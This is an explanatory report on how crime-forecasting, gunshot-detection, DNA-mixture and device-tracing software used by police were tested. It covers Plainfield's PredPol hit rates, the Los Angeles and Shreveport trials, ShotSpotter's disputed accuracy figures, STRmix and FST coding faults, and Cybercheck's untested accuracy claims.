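Forecasts can be wrong nearly every time and still pick out riskier places than random selection would. For most of the Chicago alerts, nobody knows whether the alert was right.

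### Plainfield's forecasts

Plainfield, a city of about 54,000 people, bought PredPol's forecasts but hardly used them, which made it an unusually good place to test them. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* compared the city's crime reports with forecasts for February to December 2018, taken from an unsecured cloud server.

The reporters had to leave out any box that police had visited, because a patrol might have prevented the crime. Of the 38 police departments they asked for patrol records, only Plainfield supplied them for a long enough period. Officers there had visited just 129 of the 23,760 boxes, and the department said those visits were coincidental. That left 23,631 boxes to check.

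A forecast counted as right if police received a report of the predicted type of crime in the predicted place during the predicted shift, which lasted about 11 hours. The reporters used boxes 600 feet across, slightly larger than PredPol's own, to allow for imprecise addresses. Fewer than 100 forecasts were right. For robbery and aggravated assault, 32 of 5,722 were right, or 0.6 percent. For burglary, 0.1 percent were right. Recall was 10 percent, meaning that the software had forecast the place and time of 34 of the 336 reported crimes of the predicted types.

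Precision could never have been high, because the software made 80 forecasts a day in a city where police never received more than 22 crime reports of any kind in one day. Even if each of the 336 crimes had fallen in a different predicted box, only 1.4 percent of the forecasts would have been right. With so many forecasts, a few were also bound to be strikingly close. On PredPol's website, a Plainfield sergeant described a robbery ten feet from a predicted spot.

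Unreported crime makes the forecasts look worse than they were. The Markup cites a federal estimate that only 41 percent of violent crime victims told the police. If that rate applied equally everywhere in Plainfield, about 1.4 percent of the robbery and assault forecasts would have been right, instead of 0.6 percent. But randomly chosen boxes would also be right more often, by the same factor, so the software would be no better relative to chance. The comparison with chance would change only if some neighbourhoods reported more of their crime than others, as in Bogotá.

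### Better than chance and nearly always wrong

By a rough estimate, the software's predictions of robberies and aggravated assaults were right about twelve times as often as chance, and its burglary predictions only two or three times as often, though The Markup concluded that the software did slightly better than throwing darts at a map. Plainfield covers about six square miles, or some 465 boxes of the size the reporters used, which gives about 295,000 combinations of box and shift over 297 days. Police recorded 139 robberies and aggravated assaults, so a box chosen at random would have been right about 0.05 percent of the time, compared with 0.6 percent for the software.

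Random boxes are a weak comparison, though, because any officer knows that some blocks have more crime than others. In Seattle, half of reported crime over 14 years happened on 4.5 percent of blocks, so those blocks had about 11 times the average amount. Researchers identified them in hindsight and counted all crimes, but the figure suggests that a list of blocks with consistently high crime might have done about as well in Plainfield as the software did.

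Even at twelve times the hit rate expected by chance, the forecasts would hardly have helped officers catch anyone. Officers would have had to watch about 180 boxes for a whole shift each to be present for one robbery or assault. A 20-minute visit covers about 3 percent of a shift, so roughly one visit in 6,000 would have coincided with one. If forecasts are useful, it must be because patrols deter people, which hit rates can't measure.

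### The trials in Los Angeles and Kent

In *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) tested both accuracy and deterrence. Brantingham and colleagues later used the paper's Los Angeles trial, which covered 510 days in all, to compare arrests on algorithm days and analyst days.

The researchers also scored boxes that nobody sent to officers, so that patrols would not affect the measured accuracy. They ran this test over 58 days in two divisions of Kent Police in England, and in the Southwest division of Los Angeles on the days when officers had the other map. For each 12-hour shift, the algorithm and the analyst each chose 20 boxes, 150 metres across. The table shows the share of crimes that fell inside their boxes, along with the share for a simple map of the places with the most crime in the past seven days.

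| Division | Algorithm | Analyst | Seven-day map | Random boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 1.0% |

The algorithm clearly beat the analysts, who did no better than the seven-day map, although the Kent analyst spent three or four hours a day on the task. These percentages measure recall, so they aren't comparable with Plainfield's 0.6 percent, which measures precision. The algorithm's precision in Southwest was low too. It drew 40 boxes a day for 117 days, and only 46 crimes fell inside them, so about 99 percent of the boxes had no crime.

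It is less clear that the algorithm was predicting anything new. In Southwest, 97 percent of its boxes were in the same place the next day and 62 percent were still there a month later, while only 27 percent of the analyst's boxes stayed in place for even a day. Much of the algorithm's advantage may have come from staying on blocks with persistently high crime while the analyst moved boxes in response to the previous night's burglaries. A map based on a full year of records would have been harder to beat, but Mohler and colleagues did not include one in the trial. Such a map was eventually more accurate than PredPol's algorithm in most of the Baltimore scenarios.

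### Whether the forecasts reduced crime

The best-known result of the Los Angeles trial is a 7.4 percent reduction in crime. Mohler and colleagues calculated this by fitting a line to the number of crimes in a division each day and the minutes officers spent in the boxes, not by comparing algorithm days with analyst days. On algorithm days, each extra 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with 0.98 fewer crimes (standard error 0.43). At the average level of patrol, this comes to 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division, or 7.4 percent fewer than the line predicts with no patrol in the boxes.

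On analyst days, the same amount of patrol was associated with 0.47 fewer crimes, with a standard error of 0.51, so the result could easily be chance. A significant result on only one kind of day doesn't show that the effects differ between the two. The estimated effects differ by 0.51 crimes, with a standard error of about 0.67, which could also easily be chance. The US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions website nevertheless describes the 7.4 percent as a statistically significant reduction compared with the analysts' patrols.

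Patrol time also wasn't random. Officers went to the boxes when they were free, and they had more free time on quiet days. Some of the link between more patrol and less crime may therefore exist because less crime left more time for patrol.

A count of crimes on each kind of day avoids this problem, because a random draw decided which map officers received. The paper's figures make the count possible:

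- In Foothill, there were 346 crimes on 62 algorithm days and 347 on 62 analyst days.
- In Southwest, there were 981 and 986, on 117 days each.
- In North Hollywood, there were 8.7 crimes per algorithm day and 8.9 per analyst day.

The overall difference is about 1 percent. The trial was too small to rule out a benefit of several percent, but it doesn't show one. The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *Micro Places*, part of a database that grades policing studies, rates the trial "very rigorous" and the strategy "effective". The random assignment justifies the first rating, but the second relies on the fitted line.

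Five of the paper's seven authors had a stake in the result. Mohler and Brantingham co-founded PredPol, and three others sat on its board of advisers. The remaining two worked for the police forces that ran the trials. The researchers disclosed the PredPol roles and reported enough data for others to check their conclusions. They also projected that the algorithm would save about $17 million a year across Los Angeles, again compared with no patrol in the boxes.

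### Shreveport

Police in Shreveport, Louisiana, ran a trial, which RAND evaluated in 2014, to test whether a predictive map reduces crime more than an ordinary one. The department sorted six districts by crime level and randomly assigned three to use the predictive map and three to use the ordinary one. From June to December 2012, both groups could use overtime patrols against property crime. The first group sent them to blocks that a statistical model had flagged, and the second sent them to places where crimes had recently clustered.

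The model flagged blocks with at least a 40 percent chance of a property crime in the coming month. Its forecasts look far better than Plainfield's mostly because they cover a longer period. A block with a 50 percent chance of a crime in a month has about a 1 percent chance in any one 12-hour shift.

Compared with the same months of 2011, property crime fell by about 40 offences per district in the predictive group and 24 in the other. The difference of 16 had a standard error of 54, so it is not evidence of an effect, but the trial also had too little statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect) to be good evidence against one. Researchers usually want power of at least 80 percent, and Shreveport's trial had between 10 and 30 percent. Crime would have had to fall by about 30 percent for the trial to detect the change reliably, so it would probably have missed a reduction the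 size of the one reported in Los Angeles.

The districts also used the maps differently. Two, under one commander, used dedicated two-officer cars that didn't answer routine calls. In the third, officers patrolled the flagged blocks between calls and concentrated on drugs and truancy. Monthly meetings to agree on a common approach never happened. Overtime fell from about 1,200 hours a month to just over 400.

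Property crime in the first two districts fell 35 percent more than in their comparison districts during the first four months. Intensive patrols may have caused this, but RAND warned that the two groups had diverged by similar amounts before the trial. Some officers there said, on seeing a new map, that they already knew where the hot spots were. They valued the patrols and the conversations with residents more than the predictions.

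The fall in serious crime that Jabri later found is evidence for patrolling risky places, an approach that even PredPol's critics mostly accept. It doesn't show that police need an algorithm to choose those places.

### From a bang to an alert

A gunshot detector is supposed to report something that has just happened, so police can reasonably expect it to be right more often than a forecast. ShotSpotter locates a bang mainly by comparing the times at which its sensors pick it up. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so if one sensor registers the bang half a second before another, the source is about 170 metres closer to the first. Each pair of sensors places the source somewhere on a curve on the map, and the curves from several pairs cross near the source.

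Software picks out sounds that resemble gunfire, and the company's reviewers listen to the recording and check the shape of the sound wave. Fireworks are a particular problem because they are also sudden, loud and audible from far away.

*The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (Chicago Office of Inspector General, 2021) examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021, all of which a reviewer had judged to be probable gunfire. Police recorded an outcome for 41,830 of them. For 4,556, the outcome was a crime that probably involved a gun (10.9 percent of alerts with an outcome and 9.1 percent of all alerts). By far the most common outcome was "Other Police Service", from which an auditor can learn almost nothing.

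In *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood*, SoundThinking, the company behind ShotSpotter, objects that the inspectors had incomplete data and audited how police used the tool, not how well it worked. That is fair, and the inspectors acknowledged the gaps. Someone can fire into the air and drive off, leaving nothing for officers to find. But the company's reply doesn't show that the alerts for which officers found no evidence were gunshots.

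Supporters also point out that people often don't report gunfire. The inspectors cite a study of Washington, DC, in which only 12.4 percent of gunfire incidents led to an emergency call. However, the study used ShotSpotter data, so any false alarms would count as unreported gunfire and make residents seem less likely to report real gunfire than they are.

Besides sending police out for nothing, a false alert can become part of the reason for stopping or searching someone who was nowhere near it. The inspectors linked 1,056 alerts to street stops of 1,740 people, and police recovered guns after 152 of those alerts. They also read a sample of 72 other stop reports that mentioned ShotSpotter. In ten, officers cited how often alerts occurred in the area as a reason for stopping or searching someone. One man had sworn at officers and made a rude gesture, and they noticed something heavy in his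 pocket. They cited the many alerts nearby as a reason to think it was a gun, patted him down and found no weapon.

### Three accuracy figures from the same alerts

The New York City Comptroller's results were similar to those of Chicago's inspectors. In eight sampled months of 2022 and 2023, police confirmed between 8 and 20 percent of gunshot alerts as shootings. In June 2023, officers spent about 427 hours on alerts they didn't confirm.

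A company spokesperson told ASIS International, an association for security professionals, that ShotSpotter had been 97 percent accurate across all its police customers over four years. The spokesperson said a data analytics firm, Edgeworth Analytics, had verified the figure. Most of the gap between 13 percent and 97 percent comes from the unsettled alerts. Of New York's 940 alerts in June 2023, 771 were unsettled and only 47 were unfounded.

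| Treatment of the 771 unsettled alerts | Calculation | Share "correct" |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 122 of 940 | 13% |
| Leave them out | 122 of 169 | 72% |
| Count them as right | 893 of 940 | 95% |

Only the last method gets close to the company's figure of 97 percent. That rate is therefore hard to reach unless an alert counts as correct until someone shows it was wrong. Police can seldom show this, because an empty street looks much the same after a firework as after a missed shot.

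Under New York's contract, false alarms could also raise ShotSpotter's score substantially. In February 2022, ShotSpotter sent 105 alerts in Manhattan and missed or misclassified 30 shootings, for a score of 105 out of 135, or 78 percent. If it had sent another 100 alerts about fireworks, its score would have risen to 205 out of 235, or 87 percent.

Buyers of AI assistants, too, should ask how a vendor's accuracy figure treats doubtful cases. These buyers have one advantage, since a detective can usually settle a doubtful flag on a jail call by listening to the call.

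### The prosecution of Michael Williams

On 31 May 2020, during unrest in Chicago over the murder of George Floyd, Michael Williams gave a lift to a 25-year-old neighbour, Safarian Herring. Someone shot Herring while he was in the car, and he died. Williams told police that the bullet had come in through an open window. In August, police arrested Williams, who was in his mid-sixties, and prosecutors charged him with murder.

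The key evidence against Williams was a loud bang that ShotSpotter's sensors had picked up and video of a car driving through an intersection, according to the Associated Press' *Police jailed a man for murder; algorithm was key evidence* (2021). Prosecutors argued that Williams had fired the shot inside the car. But WTTW News' *A Chicago Man Was Charged With Murder Based on a ShotSpotter Alert* reported that ShotSpotter's contract with the city warned that police usually couldn't rely on the system to detect gunfire inside vehicles or buildings. Williams spent nearly a year in jail before prosecutors asked the judge to dismiss the case because they had too little evidence.

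The Pulitzer Center, whose grantees carried out the Associated Press investigation, wrote that the system first labelled the sound a firecracker and placed it a mile away. The Associated Press revised its article after publication, as The Root's *WTF* noted, so these details call for some caution.

The company disputes its part in the case. SoundThinking (2026) points out that police arrested Williams nearly three months after the alert and that the arrest report didn't mention ShotSpotter. It also says that when it learned of the prosecutors' theory, it contacted them on its own initiative to say that the acoustic evidence didn't support a shot inside the car. According to the company, the defence had the same recordings and hadn't raised the point.

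Somebody shot Herring, so the ShotSpotter alert may well have been a correct report of gunfire. But the prosecution needed to know which side of a car window the shot came from. New York's contract counts a shot as located if the system places it within 25 metres, which is several car lengths. Even if ShotSpotter were right about every gunshot, its location estimate alone could not have settled the question.

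Chicago agreed to pay Williams $500,000 in 2026, without admitting that his claims were valid. The previous August, it had agreed to pay $90,000 to two men who said officers had wrongly stopped them because of ShotSpotter alerts. ShotSpotter had served as evidence in about 200 cases nationwide by the time of the 2021 investigation, according to the Pulitzer Center.

### Chicago after ShotSpotter

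Chicago's mayor switched off its gunshot alert system in September 2024, against the wishes of the city council and the police superintendent. Supporters of the system warned that gun violence would surge. Rob Vargas, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, found that homicides in the areas that had had sensors fell by about 32 percent between January and late September 2025, according to WTTW News. Fatal shootings across the city fell by 32.7 percent that year.

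The feared surge didn't happen, and the areas that lost their sensors seem to have done about as well as the rest of the city. The figures can't show whether faster alerts would have saved a few more people. Supporters say that officers sometimes reached victims nobody had reported. That is plausible, but the city never used the alerts to send paramedics. Earlier research gives little reason to expect a large effect. The Chicago Office of Inspector General cites a study of 68 large metropolitan counties from 1999 to 2016 that found ShotSpotter had no significant effect on gun homicides or arrests.

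Chicago has since asked companies for a system that can report gunfire within 60 seconds with 95 percent accuracy. The measured accuracy will depend heavily on how the city counts alerts that officers can neither confirm nor rule out, as the New York figures show.

### The end of Geolitica

Plainfield paid $20,500 for its first year of forecasts and $15,500 for a second. A police captain there told The Markup that the department barely used the software, if at all, and that the money might have done more good in its summer mentoring scheme for children. Reporters asked the other 37 departments for an arrest that resulted directly from a forecast, and none could name one. Officers in Elgin, Illinois, felt they could make similar predictions from experience. When the department raised its concerns, the company warned that the software might not work well in places with little crime.

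Los Angeles eventually dropped the forecasts and Santa Cruz, California, banned them. The company, by then called Geolitica, had started to sell itself as a manager of patrol data. It offered police in San Ramon, California, three packages. Only the most expensive included automated patrol guidance, and the department bought the cheapest.

Geolitica planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking hired Geolitica's engineers and began moving its customers to SoundThinking's own patrol product. SoundThinking was also acquiring some of Geolitica's intellectual property, but told The Markup that it had not bought any of the crime prediction code.

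## How DNA and device-tracing software was tested

A DNA program's main result is a likelihood ratio. No sample comes with a correct ratio, so nobody can check the result the way reporters could check Plainfield's forecasts against crime reports. Laboratories instead mix DNA from known donors and test how well the program distinguishes those donors from other people.

STRmix and TrueAllele, the two most widely used programs, have done well in many such tests. Disputes have mostly been about samples unlike the tested ones, or software that changed after the tests. Cybercheck, which police bought to place suspects' devices near crime scenes, has much less testing to support it. Its founder has testified that it keeps no record of how it calculates its accuracy figures.

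### From a mixed sample to a likelihood ratio

A DNA profile covers about 20 places in the genome, called loci, where a short stretch of DNA repeats. The number of repeats varies from person to person. Each version of a locus is called an allele and is named for its number of repeats, so someone who inherited 14 repeats from one parent and 16 from the other is "14,16" at that locus. The laboratory copies the DNA many times, and a machine plots the result as a row of peaks. A peak's position identifies the allele, and its height, measured in relative fluorescence units (rfu), roughly indicates how much of that allele the sample contained.

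In a mixture, everyone's peaks appear on the same plot. Copying also becomes erratic when there is very little DNA. An allele may produce no visible peak (drop-out), or a stray fragment may add a peak that doesn't come from anyone in the mixture (drop-in).

In an invented case, a woman scratches an attacker and the laboratory tests DNA from under her fingernails. At one locus, her alleles are 12 and 14, and the plot shows peaks at 12, 14 and 16, so the 16 came from someone else. The 14 peak is taller than the 12 peak, which suggests the other person also has a 14. Suppose 20 percent of the alleles in the population are 12s, 10 percent are 14s and 10 percent are 16s. If all the other person's alleles were detected, there are three possible genotypes.

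| Other person's genotype | Share of population (p) | Probability of these peaks (w) | p × w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14,16 | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.016 |
| 12,16 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.004 |
| 16,16 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

The likelihood ratio for a suspect is

LR = w(suspect's genotype) / Σ (p × w)

The denominator adds up to 0.021, the probability of the peaks if the other person is a random member of the population. A suspect with genotype 14,16 therefore gets a ratio of 0.8/0.021, or about 38, while a suspect with genotype 12,16 gets about 5. A method that ignored peak heights would give both about 14.

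Now suppose the suspect is 16,18, although there is no peak at 18. The program has to allow for drop-out, and its assumption about drop-out can determine whether the missing peak counts for or against him. About 12 percent of people have one 16 and one allele that isn't on the plot. If the program puts the probability of these peaks at 5 percent for such a person, the suspect's ratio is 0.05/0.027, or 1.9, which slightly favours his having contributed. If it puts the probability at 1 percent, the ratio is 0.01/0.0222, or 0.45, which slightly favours his not having contributed.

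The program repeats the calculation at every locus and multiplies the results, so small differences compound. A ratio of 2 at each of 20 loci gives a product of about a million, while a ratio of 1.5 gives about 3,300.

Real programs also have to estimate how much DNA each person left and how badly it has degraded. STRmix searches randomly through a huge number of combinations, spending most of its time on those that explain the peaks well. Because the search is random, two runs on the same sample give slightly different ratios. The analyst still makes some of the most important decisions, including how many people contributed.

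### Testing without a true answer

Someone who mixes a test sample knows whose DNA went into it but not the right likelihood ratio, because that depends on assumptions about things like drop-out. Butler, Iyer and colleagues (2024) conclude in *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, a review for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that analysts assign likelihood ratios rather than measure them. They write that "there is no single, true likelihood ratio" for any given sample.

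A laboratory can still test whether contributors get ratios above 1 and non-contributors get ratios below 1. It can also test whether the program is well calibrated, meaning that a ratio of about 1,000, for example, occurs a thousand times as often for contributors as for non-contributors. No more than one non-contributor in a million should get a ratio of a million or higher, so checking the largest ratios takes millions of comparisons.

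New York City's medical examiner ran such tests on its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST). Its staff made 439 mixtures of two or three people's DNA and compared them with the known contributors and with 1,246 people who had not contributed. *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, 2019) reports that in 0.03 percent of the comparisons with non-contributors, FST wrongly favoured the conclusion that the person had contributed DNA.

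FST missed real contributors far more often. When Matthews and colleagues ran the same mixtures again, about one in five comparisons with a known contributor gave a ratio below 1. In 15 percent of all comparisons with known contributors, the ratio was below 1 in 1,000, which counts as "very strong" support that the person did not contribute. In a smaller test, about 99 percent of non-contributors had a ratio that low. On those figures, such a ratio was only about seven times as common for non-contributors as for contributors, when it should have been over a thousand times as common.

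The program may not be the only cause of these results, because some samples came from objects that several people had handled, such as a computer mouse, and a few of those people may have left no detectable DNA. Even so, the figures are a reason not to rule someone out on a low FST ratio alone.

Tests also show where a program stops working well. The medical examiner also made four-person mixtures but in the end did not validate FST for them. New York City's *Internal validation STRmix 2.7* reports that in its laboratory's tests, the ratios for known contributors generally rose with the amount of DNA. The largest exercise described in *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, a 2026 review, pooled 2,825 mixtures from 31 laboratories and found that STRmix performed consistently across different kits, machines and mixture ratios.

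Programs can exclude random strangers more easily than relatives, because relatives share more alleles. Matthews and colleagues point out that most programs assume the contributors are unrelated. They mention an assault case involving a group of Hasidic men, in which people questioned whether the software could tell members of a close-knit community apart.

### The limits that PCAST and NIST set

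In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) accepted DNA analysis of one person's sample or a simple mixture of two, but was much more cautious about complex mixtures. The published evidence supported some programs for three-person mixtures in which the minor contributor supplied at least 20 percent of the intact DNA, according to the passage quoted in the DC Department of Forensic Sciences' *SAB Statement in Response to PCAST Report*. The statement called PCAST's report scientifically unsound.

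TrueAllele's developer, Mark Perlin, told PCAST about 34 validation studies, seven of them in peer-reviewed journals. His company, Cybergenetics, says one study covered mixtures of up to five people, with contributors who supplied as little as 1 percent of the DNA.

PCAST asked for further evidence and considered more than 400 papers, most of which it had already seen. In its addendum, PCAST (2017) still concluded that studies had tested complex mixtures only within a limited range. It argued that experience, accreditation and good professional practice can't establish that a method works, and that a method has been shown to work only on the kinds of problems it was tested on. The 20 percent line was a judgement about the studies published by 2016, so later studies could move it, but a laboratory still needs tests on samples like the one in the case.

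NIST set out to judge how reliable DNA mixture interpretation was, and published a draft in June 2021. It received 63 sets of comments and gave up on an overall verdict, largely because there is no true likelihood ratio to measure accuracy against. An average over many programs and kinds of sample would also be little help in judging a particular case.

In the final review, from December 2024, Butler and colleagues called probabilistic genotyping the best available tool for mixtures, but said that validation data from known samples of similar complexity must support its use in any given case. They found that the public data were not detailed enough for outsiders to judge how reliable the practice is. Most proficiency tests for analysts used single-person samples or simple two-person mixtures with plenty of DNA, which are much easier than many real cases.

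Several laboratories invited the NIST team to look at their validation studies privately. The team declined because readers would still have had no data to check and would have had to trust NIST instead of the laboratories.

Butler and colleagues also warn that the ratio doesn't show how or when DNA reached an object. A large bloodstain and a swab from a light switch can produce similar ratios, but a person's DNA can get onto a light switch if they shake hands with someone who then touches it.

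Courts have mostly accepted the leading programs. In December 2025, Gopee refused a defendant's request for a new hearing on whether scientists generally accept STRmix (*The People of the State of New York against Marvin Chartelain*).

### A coding fault in STRmix

In December 2014 Queensland's health department, whose laboratory used STRmix, raised a case that led its developers to a fault in the code. According to STRmix (2016), the fault affected some mixtures of three or four people, and only under a particular set of conditions:

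- The analyst assumed that one known person, such as the victim, had contributed.
- The prosecution's hypothesis included at least one unknown person as well as the suspect.
- The unknown person could have had the same profile as the known one.
- No locus ruled out the suspect.

This could happen when an analyst overestimated the number of contributors, because DNA from the known person and the suspect then accounted for all the main peaks, leaving nothing for the extra person's DNA to explain. The ratio was usually about ten times too high or too low.

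The developers sent out a corrected version within a week. South Australia's laboratory found that the correction moved the ratio in the defendant's favour in 15 of about 17,000 calculations. It reissued five statements containing six ratios. The largest change was from about 13 million to 500,000, which would probably not have changed a jury's mind. New Zealand's laboratory reviewed seven of about 3,700 profiles and reissued nothing. The developers knew of no false inclusions. But these figures come from the developers and leave out Queensland, where the problem was discovered.

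By May 2024, the company behind the DNA software STRmix had counted fifteen faults that had affected the reported likelihood ratio, most of them only slightly. The developers had thought the conditions that triggered the faults were unlikely to arise and had not specifically tested them, according to the company's *Summary of miscodes*. Early versions set the starting point of the random search by multiplying the day, hour, minute and second. Between midnight and 1 a.m. the hour is zero, so every run started in that hour used the same starting point. Another fault was fixed in one series of versions and came back in later ones when programmers tried to make the code more efficient.

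A public list of faults counts in STRmix's favour, because a product without one may simply not have been checked. The list is also a good reason to repeat tests whenever the software changes.

### The undisclosed step in New York's program

New York's laboratory began using FST on cases in April 2011 and soon took it offline because of a problem with the software's mathematics. Programmers changed the code, and the laboratory put FST back into use that summer after a "performance check". The laboratory did not run another full validation study or tell the state commission that had approved the program, according to ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*.

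The laboratory refused for five years to let defence experts see the code. In 2016 a federal judge ordered it to give them access, in the case of a man accused of possessing two guns. FST had given ratios of 156 for the DNA on one gun and 66 million for the other. The experts found a function called CheckFrequencyForRemoval, which dropped whole loci from the calculation without reporting this.

For each locus, the function added up how common the sample's alleles were in each of four population groups, and it removed the locus if the total reached 97 percent in any group. For example, a sample might have four alleles at a locus that together make up 97 percent of all the alleles in one group. Most people could have contributed to it, so the locus usually provides little evidence. But if a suspect has two copies of a rare allele that isn't in the sample, the locus is good evidence that the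 DNA isn't his, and FST would have discarded that evidence.

A total above 100 percent should be impossible, but errors and approximations could produce one. Matthews and colleagues think the laboratory used the function to get around this problem. They found no sign that the laboratory meant to disadvantage defendants.

They measured the effect by running FST with the function switched on and off. The function removed data from 104 of the laboratory's 439 validation mixtures, or 24 percent. Among 1,245 comparisons with known contributors, 36 moved to a different category on the laboratory's verbal scale. Three real contributors went from a likelihood ratio above 1 to one below 1, and one went from below 1 to above 1.

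The researchers also compared 40 of the affected mixtures with 700 non-contributors, and report that the function skewed the results towards false inclusion, but their tables only weakly support this. FST wrongly favoured inclusion in 23 of the 28,000 comparisons whether the function was on or off. Four or five comparisons changed in each direction, so the function did change which innocent people FST implicated. The false inclusion rate of 0.08 percent was higher than the original study's 0.03 percent, but it was just as high without the function, so the choice of mixtures probably explains the difference.

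That does not help a defendant whose result changed, and when the laboratory did not repeat the study, it could not have known the effect would be small. An assistant director of the laboratory said in a 2017 affidavit that the change did not affect the program's methodology and so did not need to go to the commission. The laboratory has continued to defend FST, which it had used in about 1,350 cases when it switched to a newer tool at the start of 2017. A police force that tests an AI assistant could face a similar problem if the vendor later replaces the language model.

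### Two programs and one fingernail sample

Garrett Phillips, 12, was strangled at home in Potsdam, New York, in October 2011. Police suspected Oral "Nick" Hillary, who had dated the boy's mother. The state police laboratory could exclude Hillary from every sample from the apartment that allowed a comparison, except a DNA mixture from under the fingernails of the boy's left hand, for which it could neither include nor exclude him.

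The mixture was about 100 parts Garrett's DNA to one part someone else's. Prosecutors ended up with three different answers about it:

- TrueAllele's result was inconclusive, according to the court. In an email, Perlin wrote that there was no statistical support for a match.
- STRmix gave a ratio of 526,000 in favour of Hillary having contributed, with a lower bound of 335,000.
- An older statistic, which estimates how rarely a random person would match, came to 39 million.

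John Buckleton, one of STRmix's developers, produced the second and third figures. STRmix's *The People of the State of New York versus Oral Nicholas Hillary* reports that eleven alleles across three copies of the profile matched Hillary's, and none was unexplained. But some of Hillary's alleles did not appear in the profile, so the result depended partly on how the program treated drop-out. Buckleton testified that the older statistic "doesn't do a fair job for the defendant" in such a case.

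The police laboratory had never tested STRmix on its own equipment, so Buckleton took settings from other sources. For example, he set the drop-in rate to zero because the laboratory had not measured one. Catena (2016) noted in his ruling in *The People of the State of New York against Oral Nicholas Hillary* that a higher rate would have helped Hillary. Buckleton acknowledged that this was the "next best practice" and said he expected the program to tolerate small inaccuracies.

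Catena accepted that developers had validated STRmix and that scientists generally relied on it, but he excluded the result because the laboratory that produced the data had done no internal validation. He also excluded the 39 million figure as unreliable. He acquitted Hillary in September 2016, according to Cybergenetics' *Hillary acquitted of Potsdam murder by New York judge* (2016), which also criticises its competitor's software.

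An established program was used in this case well outside the conditions that anyone had checked for that laboratory. The minor contributor supplied about 1 percent of the DNA, but PCAST's minimum for three-person mixtures, published a few weeks after the ruling, was 20 percent. Nobody knows whose DNA was under the boy's nails, so the case doesn't show which program was right.

### Many ratios from one drug bag

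In a later federal drug case in California, STRmix and TrueAllele both analysed a DNA mixture from a plastic bag, and both favoured the defendant not having contributed. STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 24 in favour of non-contribution, while TrueAllele gave between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the reference population. Thompson (2023), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, traced the gap to differences in modelling, in the estimated share of DNA from each contributor and in the analytical threshold, which is the height below which a laboratory ignores a peak.

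Both developers replied that the threshold was the main reason. The laboratory ran STRmix with a threshold of 40 rfu, which left it 24 peaks. Perlin, Butt and Wilson (2023) say in *Commentary on: Thompson WC* that TrueAllele, which doesn't rely on such a threshold, used 210 peaks, including many smaller ones. They reran STRmix at other thresholds. STRmix's own scientists did the same in *Comments arising from "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"* (2023) and also tried assuming a third contributor.

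| STRmix threshold | Assumed contributors | Ratio in favour of non-contribution | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 rfu | 2 | 3.35 | Perlin and colleagues |
| 40 rfu | 2 | 24 | Original laboratory |
| 25 rfu | 2 | 125,000 | STRmix's scientists |
| 25 rfu | 3 | 20 | STRmix's scientists |
| 20 rfu | 2 | 30.5 million | Perlin and colleagues |
| 10 rfu | 2 | 4.8 million | Perlin and colleagues |
| 10 rfu | 3 | 4 | STRmix's scientists |

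Perlin and colleagues conclude that more data yield more information. The results broadly support this, although the ratio was weaker at 10 rfu than at 20 rfu despite the additional peaks. Some very small peaks are noise, and STRmix's scientists say that including them usually does more harm than good.

Thompson, who had advised the prosecution, recommended that analysts rerun such samples with different thresholds and numbers of contributors, and report any large differences. STRmix's scientists objected that reruns can't show which ratio is best, and that analysts might be tempted to keep rerunning a sample until they got a ratio they liked. They compared the problem to deciding whether to take an umbrella when two weather forecasters disagree, where it helps to know how often each has been right, but not merely that they disagree.

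They are right that only known samples can settle which settings work best, and Thompson agrees. But a court that hears only "24" would not know that the figure could have been 4 or 30 million. In this case, every figure supported the same conclusion. The prosecutor dropped the more serious possession charge and the defendant accepted a plea agreement, so no jury had to choose between the figures.

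### Cybercheck's missing tests

Global Intelligence, a Canadian company, sold Cybercheck to American police as a way to find suspects through public data. In a promotional article on Police1, a website for police officers, an employee said that courts can restrict other surveillance methods, but police can use public data at any point in an investigation.

The software builds a "cyber profile" of a person from names, email addresses, phone numbers and other online identifiers. It then reports that the profile had "pinged" a wireless device near a crime scene, often years earlier. In a 2021 Texas murder investigation, it reported that a suspect's profile had pinged a wireless printer near the field where the victim's body lay, and listed the finding's accuracy as 97.25 percent.

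If that figure were a measured success rate, it would have to come from at least 109 test cases with known answers, because no smaller number gives 97.25 percent after rounding. The company could easily have run such a test by having volunteers carry their phones past certain routers on certain days, then checking whether Cybercheck placed them there. But its founder, Adam Mosher, has testified that the software doesn't record where its data come from, how it connects them or exactly how it calculates its accuracy rates. It keeps only data it classifies as relevant, so an outsider can't rerun the search and compare the results.

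The data Cybercheck would need may not exist. Routers don't normally publish lists of the devices that came near them. When WIRED asked how Cybercheck could know about a ping years later, an employee replied that there was "no specific single source of information", according to the AI Incident Database's copy of the article.

A detective in Aurora, Colorado, who tried to check a Cybercheck lead wrote that the software had identified a homicide suspect because of a ping to a router at a particular house. But the resident had lived there for more than 20 years and had never had a router by that name, WIRED reported. In another Aurora case, the fatal shooting of a 13-year-old, the company's staff were "adamant" that the software had found the killer, but the detective's own investigation pointed to someone else.

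In Akron, Ohio, prosecutors charged a man named Mendoza with murder after Cybercheck reported that his profile had pinged two devices near the scene. His lawyer, Donald Malarcik, investigated the software. In April 2023, defence lawyers in another case found inconsistencies in Mosher's record as an expert witness, according to the AI Incident Database. Mosher also refused to give defence experts the software, saying it was proprietary. Prosecutors in at least one Akron case kept relying on him as an expert after the problems became known.

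New York State Police cited Cybercheck in a 2023 criminal complaint over the 2003 murder of Megan McDonald. Gomez (2024) reported in *News 12 uncovers 'questionable' AI evidence used by state police* that prosecutors might not be able to use that evidence in court, and that Mosher had been accused of perjury in another state.

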